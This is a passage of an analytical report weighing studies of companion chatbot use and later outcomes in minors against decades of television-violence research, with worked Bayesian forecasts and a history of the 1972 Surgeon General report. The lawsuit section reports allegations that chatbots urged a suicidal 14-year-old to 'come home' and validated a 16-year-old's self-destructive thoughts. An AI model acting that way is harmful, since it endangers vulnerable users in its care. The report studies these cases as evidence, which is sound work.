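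The campaign group skips these steps when it says, in Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), that the children in its tests are simulated but the danger to real children is not. The danger may well be real, but a test without children can't measure it. The Youth AI Safety Institute is more careful about its own work. Its *Making AI Safety Evaluations Smarter* asks how anyone can know that a tester's idea of "harmful" matches "what actually harms a kid".

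Comparing the three kinds of evidence can at least reveal inconsistent figures. If real questions about self-harm drew harmful answers 41% of the time, about 36% of young users would have to ask one to produce the survey's 14.7%. But in the keystroke logs, only 12% of users ever sought support for sadness, anxiety or loneliness. Characters in role-play may often bring up self-harm unprompted, monitored children may confide less, or the survey figure may be too high. Transcripts with both sides of the conversations would show which, and the psychologist can ask to see them for one adolescent even though researchers can't get them for thousands.

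The psychologist could use the transcript to measure the 13-year-old's exposure to violence, counting violent acts much as the television coders did and noting who wrote each one and whether it involved a real classmate. To learn how such exposure affects adolescents, researchers have to assess users before and after it.

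## Weighing the studies of chatbot use and later outcomes

Researchers have rarely assessed minors both before and after they use a chatbot. Nagata and colleagues described only one longitudinal study of adolescents' mental health in their September 2026 review of the evidence on adolescents and generative AI. Nearly all the other evidence on minors comes from surveys that measured use and outcome at the same time. The existing trials and year-long studies followed adults and mostly measured loneliness and well-being.

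The television studies were most informative when researchers knew how aggressive the children already were, measured family background well, and kept most of their sample. Few of the chatbot studies meet even two of these conditions.

### The one result on aggression

According to Nagata and colleagues, a 2026 research brief by Coyne and colleagues found that American children who used generative AI more also showed more aggression, attention problems and emotional reactivity (getting upset easily).

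That combination is a reason for caution, because violent role-play might teach a child to threaten people, but it is hard to see how it would cause attention problems. An impulsive child could easily score high on all three measures and also use AI more. Nagata and colleagues cite another one-time study, in which adolescents who had more trouble controlling their impulses and emotions were more likely to use generative AI for schoolwork. The same adolescents may well use chatbots for other things.

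Life at home could also produce the association. In *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, adolescents who reported more emotional abuse also depended more on AI. Abuse could confound chatbot studies as a violent home confounds television studies. If abuse correlated at 0.30 with chatbot use and at 0.40 with aggression, chatbot use and aggression would correlate at 0.12 even if chatbots had no effect. That is more than the working estimate of 0.10 for television.

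Nagata and colleagues give no effect size for Coyne's result, so we can't compare it with the television figures. The result also concerns AI use in general, so, like the studies that counted hours of television, it can't show whether an hour of violent role-play does more harm than an hour of help with fractions.

### Distress that comes before dependence

The review's longitudinal study, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), followed Chinese adolescents. It used a cross-lagged panel model with much the same pair of equations as the television studies, but with AI dependence in place of violent viewing, and anxiety and depression in place of aggression. Anxious and depressed adolescents were more dependent on AI later, partly because they turned to it for company and to escape their problems, but dependence did not predict worse mental health.

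The Chinese result is the reverse of the pattern among the Columbia County boys, whose viewing predicted later aggression but whose aggression did not predict later viewing. If distress leads to dependence on AI, as the Chinese result suggests, a one-time survey will find that dependent adolescents are more distressed even where AI has done them no harm.

The paper is weaker evidence that chatbots are safe. Dependence means difficulty doing without AI, so an adolescent could spend an hour a day on violent role-play without scoring high on dependence. The adolescents were also using much less capable AI than today's, since the journal received the paper in September 2023, less than ten months after ChatGPT's release.

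Two studies that surveyed older students three times had more mixed results. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by chatbots later became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted loneliness. But feeling supported also predicted less loneliness over one of the two intervals. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* reports that students who depended more on AI were less inclined to avoid unpleasant feelings, and that this was associated with less anxiety. Its measure of dependence included worry about being replaced by AI and about keeping up with competitors, so high scores may partly reflect students' engagement with their work.

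The vocational college study also shows how unreliable cross-lagged models can be. Some students are consistently more anxious than others and also rely more on chatbots. A simple cross-lagged model can make this lasting difference look like one thing causing the other. A stricter version separates each student's usual levels of anxiety and chatbot use from temporary changes, but when the researchers tried to fit it, the calculation did not reach a solution.

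### Emotional support in Ontario schools

The largest study of minors surveyed 39,761 students in grades 4 to 12 (roughly ages 9 to 18) between May 2025 and March 2026. The University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress* reports that about 21% had asked an AI chatbot for help with their feelings or advice about relationships. Of these students, 57.7% met the study's threshold for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of the others. Medical Dialogues' *Seeking emotional support from generative AI may signal psychological distress in kids* gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.98 (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 2.04).

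The formula used for smoking and lung cancer converts these shares to a correlation of about 0.24. That is slightly higher than the 0.19 found in surveys of television and aggression, but the two can't be ranked because the Ontario researchers measured emotional problems, not aggression. They also defined exposure as asking a chatbot for help with feelings, which almost guarantees an association, since students who ask for such help are more likely to have emotional problems already.

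Serious emotional problems were still 26% more common among students who had sought support from chatbots after adjustment for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork and the sense of mattering to other people. If chatbots make students lonelier, adjusting for loneliness makes the harm look smaller than it is.

In the Ontario study, students who used AI more for schoolwork also had somewhat more emotional problems. Nagata and colleagues had concluded that use for learning is generally unrelated to poor mental health, or even goes with better mental health. It seems unlikely that schoolwork help and emotional support both cause distress, so the Ontario result suggests that something else about heavy AI users, such as academic stress, also explains part of the association between emotional problems and using AI for emotional support.

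Kamilla Bonnesen, who led the analysis, says the results don't mean AI is causing the students' difficulties, and that seeking support from it may be a sign that a young person needs more human contact. But the published percentages imply that about 14,000 students met the "clinical-level" threshold and that roughly 9,150 of them had not used AI for emotional support, so this sign misses many students. The percentages also imply that 35% of all the students met the threshold, so it includes many children who would never receive a diagnosis.

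Researchers sometimes compare new and long-standing users in a single survey to try to learn how years of use affect people. According to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of research on dependence, such a comparison doesn't make a study longitudinal. People who felt worse after a month may have stopped using the chatbot, which would leave only the people it suited among the long-standing users.

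### Trials with adults

Random assignment removes these problems. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest trial, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. They assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The assigned condition had no overall effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

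But every participant used a chatbot, so the trial compares ways of using one and can't show whether using one is harmful. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of time, so this finding is a correlation even though it comes from a randomised trial. Lonely people may have talked for longer.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (2025) did include a group without a chatbot. They assigned 183 adults either to chat with an AI companion or to play word games every day for 21 days. According to De Freitas, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

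With 183 people, the trial could easily have missed a small effect. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.20. If the groups were equal in size and the researchers compared only final scores, they would have had about a one in four chance of detecting a difference that size. If they adjusted for starting scores, and those correlated at 0.7 with the final scores, the chance would rise to a little under one in two. The result is therefore better evidence against a large effect than against one the size of television's.

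Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and that people who saw it as more human reported that it had more influence on how they dealt with others. This could mean that the chatbot affects some users and not others. But the researchers did not assign participants to see it as human, and the same participants reported both how human it seemed and how much it influenced them.

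In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, Ho, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked university students in Singapore to chat with ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a day for five days, and to keep a journal for another five. Half kept the journal first. Self-esteem was higher after journaling than after chatting. The researchers describe this as a trade-off of friendly chats.

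Journaling may instead have raised self-esteem while chatting had no effect on it. The researchers took no measurements before the first week, so nobody can tell whether this happened. They recruited 86 students but analysed only 52, mainly because the others missed the briefing or didn't follow the instructions. They also used about ten exploratory measures of well-being. If these were unrelated and chatting and journaling had the same effect on all of them, there would still be about a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference.

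None of these trials lasted more than a month, so they would miss any harm that builds up over a year.

### Adults followed for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

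The two measures may pick up different things. Someone can feel isolated this month while keeping the same friends, and the broader measure is more stable, which leaves less change for chatbot use to predict. A single question is also usually less reliable, so adjusting for people's earlier loneliness may not fully remove the differences between them, and what remains can look like an effect of chatbots. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and advise against strong conclusions. For now, the finding that use increases loneliness is tentative and needs to be tested again with the same question.

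In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, the kind of service that worries parents most. The users were aged 18 to 90, half of them 27 or younger, and 439 of them took a second survey about a year later. The researchers asked how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

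Most of the 63% loss in the sample had little to do with chatbots, which makes it less alarming than a loss that size would normally be. About 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Of the 480 or so whom the researchers could still reach, more than 90% took part. Heavier users were still less likely to return. The odds of returning were 37% lower for each standard deviation of more intensive use at the start, so the study provides the least evidence about the heaviest users. NBC's television study had a similar gap after its researchers dropped many of the more aggressive boys.

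Happier participants were also less likely to return for the second survey. Life satisfaction averaged 4.99 out of 7 among all 1,182 people in the first survey and 4.41 among those who came back for the second. Some of the fall must therefore come from the change in who answered, rather than from Character.AI users becoming less satisfied.

Chatbot use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later (β was −0.03 or −0.04, depending on the measure, and never significant). Zhang and colleagues then tested an indirect path through later use. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and heavier use at that point was associated with lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives an indirect association of −0.03 for intensity of use and −0.02 for both companionship and confiding. An effect of −0.03 would move an average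 person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 49th.

Even that small figure may not be an effect of chatbots, because later use and well-being were measured in the same survey. Someone whose partner left in the tenth month might talk to the chatbot more and feel worse by the twelfth, and the analysis would treat this as chatbot use lowering well-being. The researchers also ran the analysis with simulated values for use between the two surveys. The association stayed negative but weakened as they gave more weight to earlier use, as one would expect if some of the association reflects distress leading to use.

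Zhang and colleagues conclude that the associations with well-being were "mainly explained" by spending less time with people in person, but their coefficients don't support "mainly". For intensity of use, the part explained by time with people was −0.02. The remainder was −0.06, about three times as large, though not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The researchers also asked about time with people only in the second survey, so they can't show that it fell for anyone.

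Adults who used chatbots intensively at the start of the study used them more for companionship a year later (β = 0.32), even after adjustment for earlier companionship use. They had all used the platform for at least a month before the study began. If adolescents follow the same course, a 13-year-old who began with a gang story might later rely on the chatbot as a friend, and the psychologist would miss the change by assessing the child only at the start.

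Researchers led by Aalto University in Finland used Reddit posts rather than surveys, comparing what nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika posted in the year before and the year after they first mentioned it. The university's announcement, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, reports that the users' later posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. It calls this one of the first causal studies of the long-term effects of AI companions.

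The before-and-after design is better than a single survey, and matching similar users removes some confounding. But people in the team's 18 interviews often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. Matching on earlier posts can't correct for a crisis that began just before someone downloaded Replika. The announcement also gives no ages for the Reddit users, so the study can't count as evidence about minors.

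### Deaths, lawsuits and chat logs

The average effect can be close to zero even when a few people are severely harmed. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, concludes that studies have documented dependence and displacement in some groups of users but have not yet estimated these effects for whole populations. The most serious harms are known mainly from individual cases.

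*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known of these. Megan Garcia sued over the 2024 suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. CBS News reported that he had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. Garcia's complaint quotes his conversations with it. In one, shortly before his death, he wrote of coming home to the character, and it urged him to do so. The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused his death.

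Lawsuits over television never had evidence like this. In *DeFilippo v. NBC*, parents sued after their 13-year-old son died in 1979, apparently while copying a stunt from a talk show. They could show that the network had broadcast the stunt and that he had been watching, but they had no record of what he thought of it. The Rhode Island Supreme Court ruled for the network in 1982 on free-speech grounds and noted that, as far as it knew, nobody else had copied the stunt.

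Chat logs record what an adolescent wrote, what the chatbot replied and when. They can show which of the two brought up suicide first, and whether the chatbot urged the adolescent to get help or encouraged the plan. This is much more direct evidence about cause than proof that a television was on. A log still can't show what would have happened without the chatbot, and it leaves out what happened at school and at home. A complaint quotes only the passages that the family's lawyers selected.

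The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, are suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot validated his "most harmful and self-destructive thoughts", according to The Week's *The dark side of how kids are using AI*. If the allegations are true, chatbots that aren't sold as companions can also endanger minors.

To estimate how many suicides chatbots contribute to, researchers would need to know how many users would have died anyway. Character.AI held more than 2.1 million accounts in minors' names. Suppose each belonged to a different minor, and 5 in 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year for reasons unrelated to the service. About 105 users would die that year even if the chatbots were harmless, and some would leave distressing conversations behind. If the chatbots raised the risk by 20%, there would be about 21 more deaths. The yearly total would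 vary by about 10 in either direction by chance, so even a full count might not reveal the increase, and researchers couldn't measure it from a handful of lawsuits.

Some users also report benefits. De Freitas describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 of whom wrote, unprompted, that the chatbot had stopped them thinking about suicide. These reports deserve the same caution as the lawsuits, because a survey of current users leaves out anyone who died, just as lawsuits leave out families whose child was helped. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review with proposals for research, adds that a chatbot can feel helpful without being clinically safe.

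### How much of this concerns minors and aggression

Three of the nine main studies of chatbot use and outcomes deal with minors. One of the nine deals with aggression, and it measured use and aggression at the same time.

| Study | Participants | Design | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coyne and colleagues | US children | One survey | Aggression, attention problems, emotional reactivity |
| Huang and colleagues | Chinese adolescents | Longitudinal | Anxiety, depression, AI dependence |
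| Ontario survey | 39,761 students, grades 4–12 | One survey | Emotional problems |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 adults | Trial, four weeks | Loneliness, social contact, dependence |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | Trial, 21 days | Loneliness, social health |
| Ho and colleagues | 52 university students | Trial, five days for each activity | Attitudes to AI, self-esteem |
| Folk and Dunn | Over 2,000 adults | Longitudinal, 12 months | Loneliness, social connection |
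| Zhang and colleagues | 1,182 adults, then 439 | Longitudinal, about 12 months | Well-being |
| Aalto University | Nearly 2,000 Reddit users, ages not given | Posts a year before and after | Signs of distress in posts |

Results for adults are a poor substitute for results for minors, since the association between AI use and distress may differ by age even among adults. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) surveyed 20,847 people for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* and found generally modest associations. But among those aged 45 to 64, daily AI users had 50% higher odds of at least moderate depression. That figure is a poor guide to 13-year-olds, and an average from a sample of Character.AI users mostly in their twenties and thirties is little better.

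The missing study would have to be fairly large. Researchers need about 785 adolescents at the final assessment to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, and about 1,600 for a correlation of 0.07. If they lost participants at the rate that Zhang and colleagues did, they would have to start with about 2,100 or 4,300, respectively. They should lose fewer if they recruit through schools, where classmates could also rate each other's aggression, as they did in Columbia County. The researchers would also need the chatbot conversations to distinguish violent role-play from homework.

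A study of suicide risk would need a different sample, because very few adolescents in an ordinary school attempt suicide in a given year. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* proposes following adolescents already at high risk, such as those hospitalized for suicidal thoughts, and asking about their chatbot use and state of mind often enough to see which changes first.

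## Forecasting chatbot harm from the television evidence

Nobody has yet measured how violent role-play affects adolescents on average, so the psychologist has to forecast its effect on the 13-year-old from other evidence. Doctors have a similar problem when a child needs a drug tested only on adults. Medicine has rules for judging how well such evidence carries over, and statisticians have ways to quantify the uncertainty.

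### Rating indirect evidence

GRADE is a system that medical guideline panels use to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) explains how GRADE handles indirect evidence, meaning studies whose population, intervention, comparison or outcome differs from the one in question. The panel judges how likely each difference is to change the size of the effect substantially. If a substantial change seems likely, the panel lowers the rating by one level, sometimes two.

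| Element | Television studies | The 13-year-old | Likelihood of a lower rating in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Mostly younger children, often decades ago | An adolescent today | Low |
| Intervention (here, exposure) | Watching a fixed programme | Writing a violent story with a chatbot | Intermediate |
| Comparison | Less violent television, or less television | Whatever the adolescent would otherwise do | Substantial |
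| Outcome | Aggression | Aggression, self-harm, dependence, withdrawal | High |

The last column gives Guyatt and colleagues' judgements about medical studies. In medicine, comparisons are a problem mainly when a trial tests a new drug against a placebo even though a good treatment already exists. The equivalent mistake here would be to compare an hour of role-play with an hour of nothing, when the adolescent might otherwise spend that hour playing Grand Theft Auto.

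A two-level reduction is most often appropriate when researchers measured a substitute for the outcome that patients care about. For example, some early studies of treatments for kidney disease measured calcium and phosphate, while patients worried about fractures and heart attacks. Aggression is an even poorer guide to self-harm than calcium and phosphate are to those outcomes. A substitute is useful only if a change in it makes a change in the real outcome likely, and there is little reason to think that a 13-year-old who insults people slightly more often is therefore more likely to self-harm.

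GRADE's approach to drug side effects gives little support for borrowing from television research. Side effects are often similar whatever illness a drug treats, so panels may lower the rating for harms only once or not at all when the evidence comes from patients with a different illness. Those patients take the same drug, whereas the 13-year-old is using something different from television. The antibody treatments for COVID-19 are a closer parallel. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that they reduced deaths, but the protein they bind to was different in the omicron variant, and laboratory tests showed that they worked much less well against it. A World Health Organization panel recommended against them without waiting for new trials, because the mechanism behind the earlier results no longer applied. Television research is similarly weak evidence about a chatbot responding to a real plan for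 revenge, because a programme can't respond to the viewer.

Guyatt and colleagues still prefer very uncertain indirect evidence to none. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, evidence from patients whose severe lung failure had other causes supported some useful recommendations, but similar use of indirect evidence also encouraged misplaced enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin. It is generous to rate the evidence that television causes a lasting rise in ordinary aggression as moderate, and under these rules even that rating falls to low when the evidence is applied to chatbots.

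### Hill's remark on analogy

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. The last was analogy. The drug thalidomide and the rubella virus had both turned out to cause birth defects, so Hill thought doctors should accept "slighter but similar evidence" against another drug or virus in pregnancy.

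Hill's remark means that analogy reduces the amount of direct evidence needed but does not eliminate the need for it. The television effect is small and disputed, so it should lower the standard of evidence for chatbots much less than a dramatic precedent like thalidomide would. Hill added that none of his nine considerations could prove causation and none was indispensable.

*The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* quotes a harsher objection from the epidemiologists Kenneth Rothman and Sander Greenland, that scientists "can find analogies everywhere". A companion chatbot resembles a television drama, but it also resembles a diary, a pen pal and a friend who approves of everything, and each comparison would give a different forecast. Television is a convenient comparison because it has the largest body of research, but it isn't necessarily the closest one.

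### Discounting older data

Bayesian statistics can express Hill's idea in numbers. The analyst describes what earlier evidence suggests, including how uncertain it is, and then updates that description with new data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows drug companies to use adult trials in this way when they test a drug on children. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), warns that adult data given full weight would often overwhelm the results from children. It suggests keeping the adult estimate as the starting point but making it more uncertain. How much more depends on, among other things, how similar the populations and outcomes are and how recent the data are. Television research is dated, since the Quebec children were watching in 2001 and 2002.

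In *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another*, Wang, Mercier and colleagues (2026) found 218 such methods in 159 papers. One of the simplest, the commensurate prior, would treat the effect of chatbots as equal to the effect of television plus an unknown difference. The analyst has to decide how large that difference could be.

Doubts about a study's quality are worth separating from doubts about its relevance. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) did this for eight studies of a treatment in pregnancy, only one of which was a randomised trial. Allowing for both kinds of doubt almost tripled the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the combined estimate. For the 13-year-old, confounding in the television studies is a problem of quality, while the difference between watching and role-play is a problem of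 relevance that would remain even if the television studies were perfect.

### A worked forecast for the 13-year-old

All the inputs to this forecast are assumptions. The television effect on aggression is a standardised coefficient of 0.08, near the lower end of the working range from the pooled television research. Its standard deviation is 0.04, which gives a range of about 0 to 0.16. The coefficients that Pagani and colleagues found for boys each have a chance error of about 0.03, so a standard deviation of 0.04 also leaves a little room for confounding.

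The first step is to allow for the difference between the two media. Suppose the chatbot effect could be higher or lower than the television effect, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for the difference. Independent uncertainties combine through their squares:

$$\sqrt{0.04^2 + 0.10^2} = \sqrt{0.0116} \approx 0.108$$

Before anyone studies chatbots directly, the forecast is therefore that each standard deviation of exposure raises aggression by 0.08 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.13 to 0.29. Assuming the 13-year-old's exposure is two standard deviations above average, the predicted rise in aggression is 0.16 standard deviations. That would move an otherwise average adolescent to the 56th percentile of aggression, with a range from the 40th to the 72nd. The parents can't tell from the television evidence alone whether the role-play makes their child more or less aggressive, but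 the evidence makes a very large average effect unlikely.

Now suppose that a future study follows about 400 adolescents who use chatbots and finds an effect of 0.15, with a standard error of 0.05. The second step is to weight each source by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

$$\text{television: } \frac{1}{0.0116} \approx 86 \qquad \text{chatbot study: } \frac{1}{0.05^2} = 400$$

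Television gets 86 parts out of 486, or about 18% of the weight. The third step is to take the weighted average:

$$0.177 \times 0.08 + 0.823 \times 0.15 \approx 0.138$$

The standard deviation of this combined estimate is 1/√486, or about 0.045, which gives a 95% range of 0.05 to 0.23. The 13-year-old would now be at about the 61st percentile.

If we had treated television and chatbots as the same exposure, the television estimate's precision would have been 1/0.04², or 625. The older television research would have received 61% of the weight, more than the only chatbot study, and the combined estimate would have been about 0.107.

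The power prior, another way to discount old data, counts each earlier participant as a fraction of a person. By Wang and colleagues' formula, the allowance of 0.10 is equivalent to counting the television evidence at about one seventh of its size. Readers who find a standard deviation of 0.10 hard to picture can consider whether seven television viewers provide as much information as one chatbot user.

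### How the answer moves with the allowance

| Allowance for the difference between media | Weight on television | Combined estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same exposure) | 61% | 0.107 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 38% | 0.123 | 0.05 to 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 18% | 0.138 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| 0.20 | 6% | 0.146 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Television ignored | 0% | 0.150 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

Allowing for differences between television and chatbots changes the top of the range much more than the bottom, so someone who treats the two media as the same will mostly underestimate how bad the effect could be. The difference for the 13-year-old is still modest. The chance of being among the most aggressive 5% is 7.5% with an estimate of 0.107 and 8.3% with an estimate of 0.138.

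The choice matters more when the chatbot study is small. With about 100 adolescents, the standard error would be 0.10, and the same result of 0.15 would give a combined estimate of 0.118 with the allowance and 0.090 without it. Early chatbot studies are likely to be small, so omitting the allowance would distort the early estimates most.

The assumed television effect matters less. Starting from 0.10 instead of 0.08 changes the combined estimate only from 0.138 to 0.141.

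There is no formula for choosing the allowance, but *Dietary energy density and adiposity*, a meta-analysis, describes one way to do it. Five people who knew the subject discussed each study, then each separately wrote down a range that they thought was twice as likely to contain the study's bias as not. Anyone who thought studies of adults were irrelevant to children could give them a very wide range, which in effect gave them no weight. Under this method, an allowance of 0.10 corresponds to a range of about −0.10 to +0.10. A reader who finds that range too narrow or too wide can change the allowance and repeat the three steps.

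As one check, the long-term video game studies averaged about 0.06 to 0.08 after adjustment, within 0.04 of the television estimate of 0.10. A single gap doesn't show how much media differ in general, but it suggests that an allowance of 0.10 is generous for a gang story that stays fictional, and that 0.05 would be defensible. An allowance of 0.05 would be too small for a story about real classmates, because neither television viewers nor game players had stories like that.

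So far we have discounted the television evidence but not the chatbot study. The study's standard error accounts only for chance, and confounding by hostility could inflate its result too. If we give the study an allowance of 0.05 for confounding, the combined estimate falls to 0.129 and the range widens to 0.01 to 0.25. This estimate still assumes that the biases in the two bodies of research are unrelated. If hostility inflates the results of both, combining them will not remove the error.

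A fixed allowance also gives the television estimate the same weight however much the chatbot result differs from it. The FDA describes an alternative, the mixture prior, which gives earlier evidence less weight when the results conflict. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that the television estimate applies directly to chatbots and a 50% chance that it is almost uninformative, which we represent with a prior that has the same centre but a standard deviation of 0.30. If the chatbot study's estimate is 0.15, the probability that the television estimate applies rises to 73%, and the combined estimate is 0.118. If the study's estimate is 0.30, that probability falls to about 2%, and the combined estimate is 0.29. This is a sensible safeguard, but the answer depends on the initial 50%, which is as much a judgement as the allowance was.

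Guyatt and colleagues doubt that such modelling is worth the trouble. When they discuss substitute outcomes, they call the likely gain in rigour marginal and leave the modelling out of their core method. They have a point, since the calculation can't make the television evidence more relevant. But if a panel merely rates the evidence "low", the psychologist can't see that the weight on television could be 18% or 61%, depending on an unstated judgement.

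### What an average hides

The forecast assumes that the effect is roughly the same for everyone with the same exposure. Suppose instead that a chatbot raises some harmful outcome by two standard deviations in 1% of users and doesn't affect the rest. Someone in the 1% who started at the 50th percentile would end up at about the 98th. The average shift across all users is

$$0.01 \times 2 + 0.99 \times 0 = 0.02$$

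This is a quarter of the assumed television coefficient, and most reviewers would call it negligible. It is also very hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of finding a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{15.7}{0.02^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

people in each group. Even the Ontario survey had only about half as many students as the comparison would require.

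Researchers can do better by counting extreme cases instead of comparing averages. On a bell curve, about 1.3 people in 1,000 score more than three standard deviations above the mean. If 1% of users shift by two standard deviations, the rate rises to about 2.9 in 1,000. The number of extreme cases more than doubles while the average barely moves. Detecting that increase would take about 13,500 people per group, which is still a large study. (Real scores seldom follow a bell curve that far out, so these figures are rough.)

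Recruiting people who are more likely to be affected helps much more. If 20% of participants were susceptible instead of 1%, the average shift would be 0.4, and about 130 people per group would be enough. That supports the proposal to follow adolescents already at high risk, if researchers can correctly identify them.

Television research can't supply the missing 1%. Its averages could also hide a small group of badly affected viewers, but there is no reason to expect the same children to be vulnerable to both a violent programme and a chatbot that encourages self-harm.

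### No severe events among 439 people

A company might cite a study in which nobody came to serious harm. The follow-up survey of 439 Character.AI users by Zhang and colleagues asked about matters such as life satisfaction and loneliness, not severe events. But suppose it had asked about hospital treatment for self-harm and nobody had reported any.

If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no case among 439 people is (1 − *p*)⁴³⁹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/439, or 1 in 146. The study could therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence, but not a rate just below 1 in 146. Among 2.1 million minors, roughly the number of accounts Character.AI held in minors' names, that rate would mean about 14,000 cases.

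The real limit would be weaker, because 108 of the 439 people had stopped using chatbots by the second survey. That leaves 331 continuing users and a limit of about 1 in 110. People in hospital would also be less likely to answer the survey, and people who had died could not. The participants were adults, so even a perfect count would not give a rate for 13-year-olds.

To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, researchers would need to study about 30,000 people and find no cases. In practice, some cases unrelated to chatbots would occur, so they would also need a comparison group. A small study with no severe events shows that such events are not common among its participants, but it doesn't show that the product is safe.

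### Which outcomes television can forecast

| Outcome | Forecast from research on television violence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary aggression, fictional role-play | Usable |
| Ordinary aggression, real people in the story | Weak |
| Criminal violence | None |
| Self-harm | None |
| Dependence | None |
| Withdrawal from people | Weak |

Television evidence is best suited to forecasting ordinary aggression, because television researchers measured the same outcome and their estimate turned out to be roughly right for video games. The forecast is a usable starting point, though a good chatbot study should soon outweigh it. It is weak when a chatbot story includes real classmates, because it could then be far off and would probably underestimate the harm. For criminal violence, the television estimates are too unreliable to use for television, let alone chatbots.

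Television violence research gives no forecast for self-harm because the main studies concentrated on harm to other people. Research on how viewers respond to suicides in news and drama would be more relevant.

A missing forecast should not be treated as a forecast of no harm. Suppose someone enters zero for the effect on self-harm, with the same standard deviation of 0.04, because television researchers never studied that effect. A chatbot study that found an effect of 0.15 would then produce a combined estimate of only 0.06. When television research provides no estimate, the starting uncertainty should be wide enough that the combined estimate depends almost entirely on the chatbot data.

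Research on television violence is a weak basis for forecasting whether minors will become dependent on companion chatbots. Many children watched television out of habit, but the studies did not measure distress at being without it or attachment to something that replied. Clinicians can learn more about dependence from studies of chatbot users, even adult ones.

The television evidence at least suggests that heavy chatbot use could increase withdrawal from people. Heavy viewers in the New Zealand cohort had weaker ties to parents and friends, though people with weak ties may simply watch more. Television studies also can't show what happens when a chatbot takes over part of a friend's role. Among the adults that Zhang and colleagues followed, heavier chatbot users spent less time with people in person (β = −0.17), although the survey measured both at the same time. The psychologist will learn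 more by asking how often the 13-year-old has seen friends this month and whether that has changed since the role-play began.

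## Deciding how much evidence a restriction needs

Legislators, judges and parents must decide what to do about companion chatbots while the forecast effect on aggression still ranges from a small decrease to a sizeable increase. Officials and judges faced a similar choice over violent television and games, and they disagreed widely about how much proof a restriction needed, even though they were weighing much the same kind of evidence.

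### A tentative finding in 1972

In 1969 Senator John Pastore asked for a study of whether violent programmes harm children. The government spent $1 million on 23 research projects and told the Surgeon General's Scientific Advisory Committee on Television and Social Behavior to report scientific findings without recommending policy. The committee therefore never had to say how much evidence would justify a restriction.

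*Television and Growing Up*, the 1972 report to the US Surgeon General, examined whether experiments and surveys agreed and whether anything else could explain their results. By that standard, it found a "preliminary and tentative indication" that watching violence on television causes aggression, but only in children already predisposed to aggression and only in some settings. The evidence did not show whether those children were a small or a large share of the audience.

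Journalists reported this in opposite ways. In January 1972, NZPA-Reuter's *TV violence has “little effect”* gave a reassuring account. A decade later, Charlayne Hunter-Gault said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *TV Violence* that the committee had found television violence made violent behaviour more likely. The first account has some basis, because the committee called the effect small compared with causes such as parental attitudes. The second leaves out the word "tentative" and the difference between aggression and violence.

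The committee's membership also caused a dispute. The Surgeon General, William Stewart, had sent broadcasters a list of 40 candidates and asked which they considered inappropriate. They struck out seven, including Albert Bandura, and the final committee had one member from NBC and one from CBS. The committee called this procedure a "serious error". But the veto can't fully explain the report's cautious wording, since the tobacco industry had a similar veto over the smoking committee, which still concluded that cigarettes cause lung cancer.

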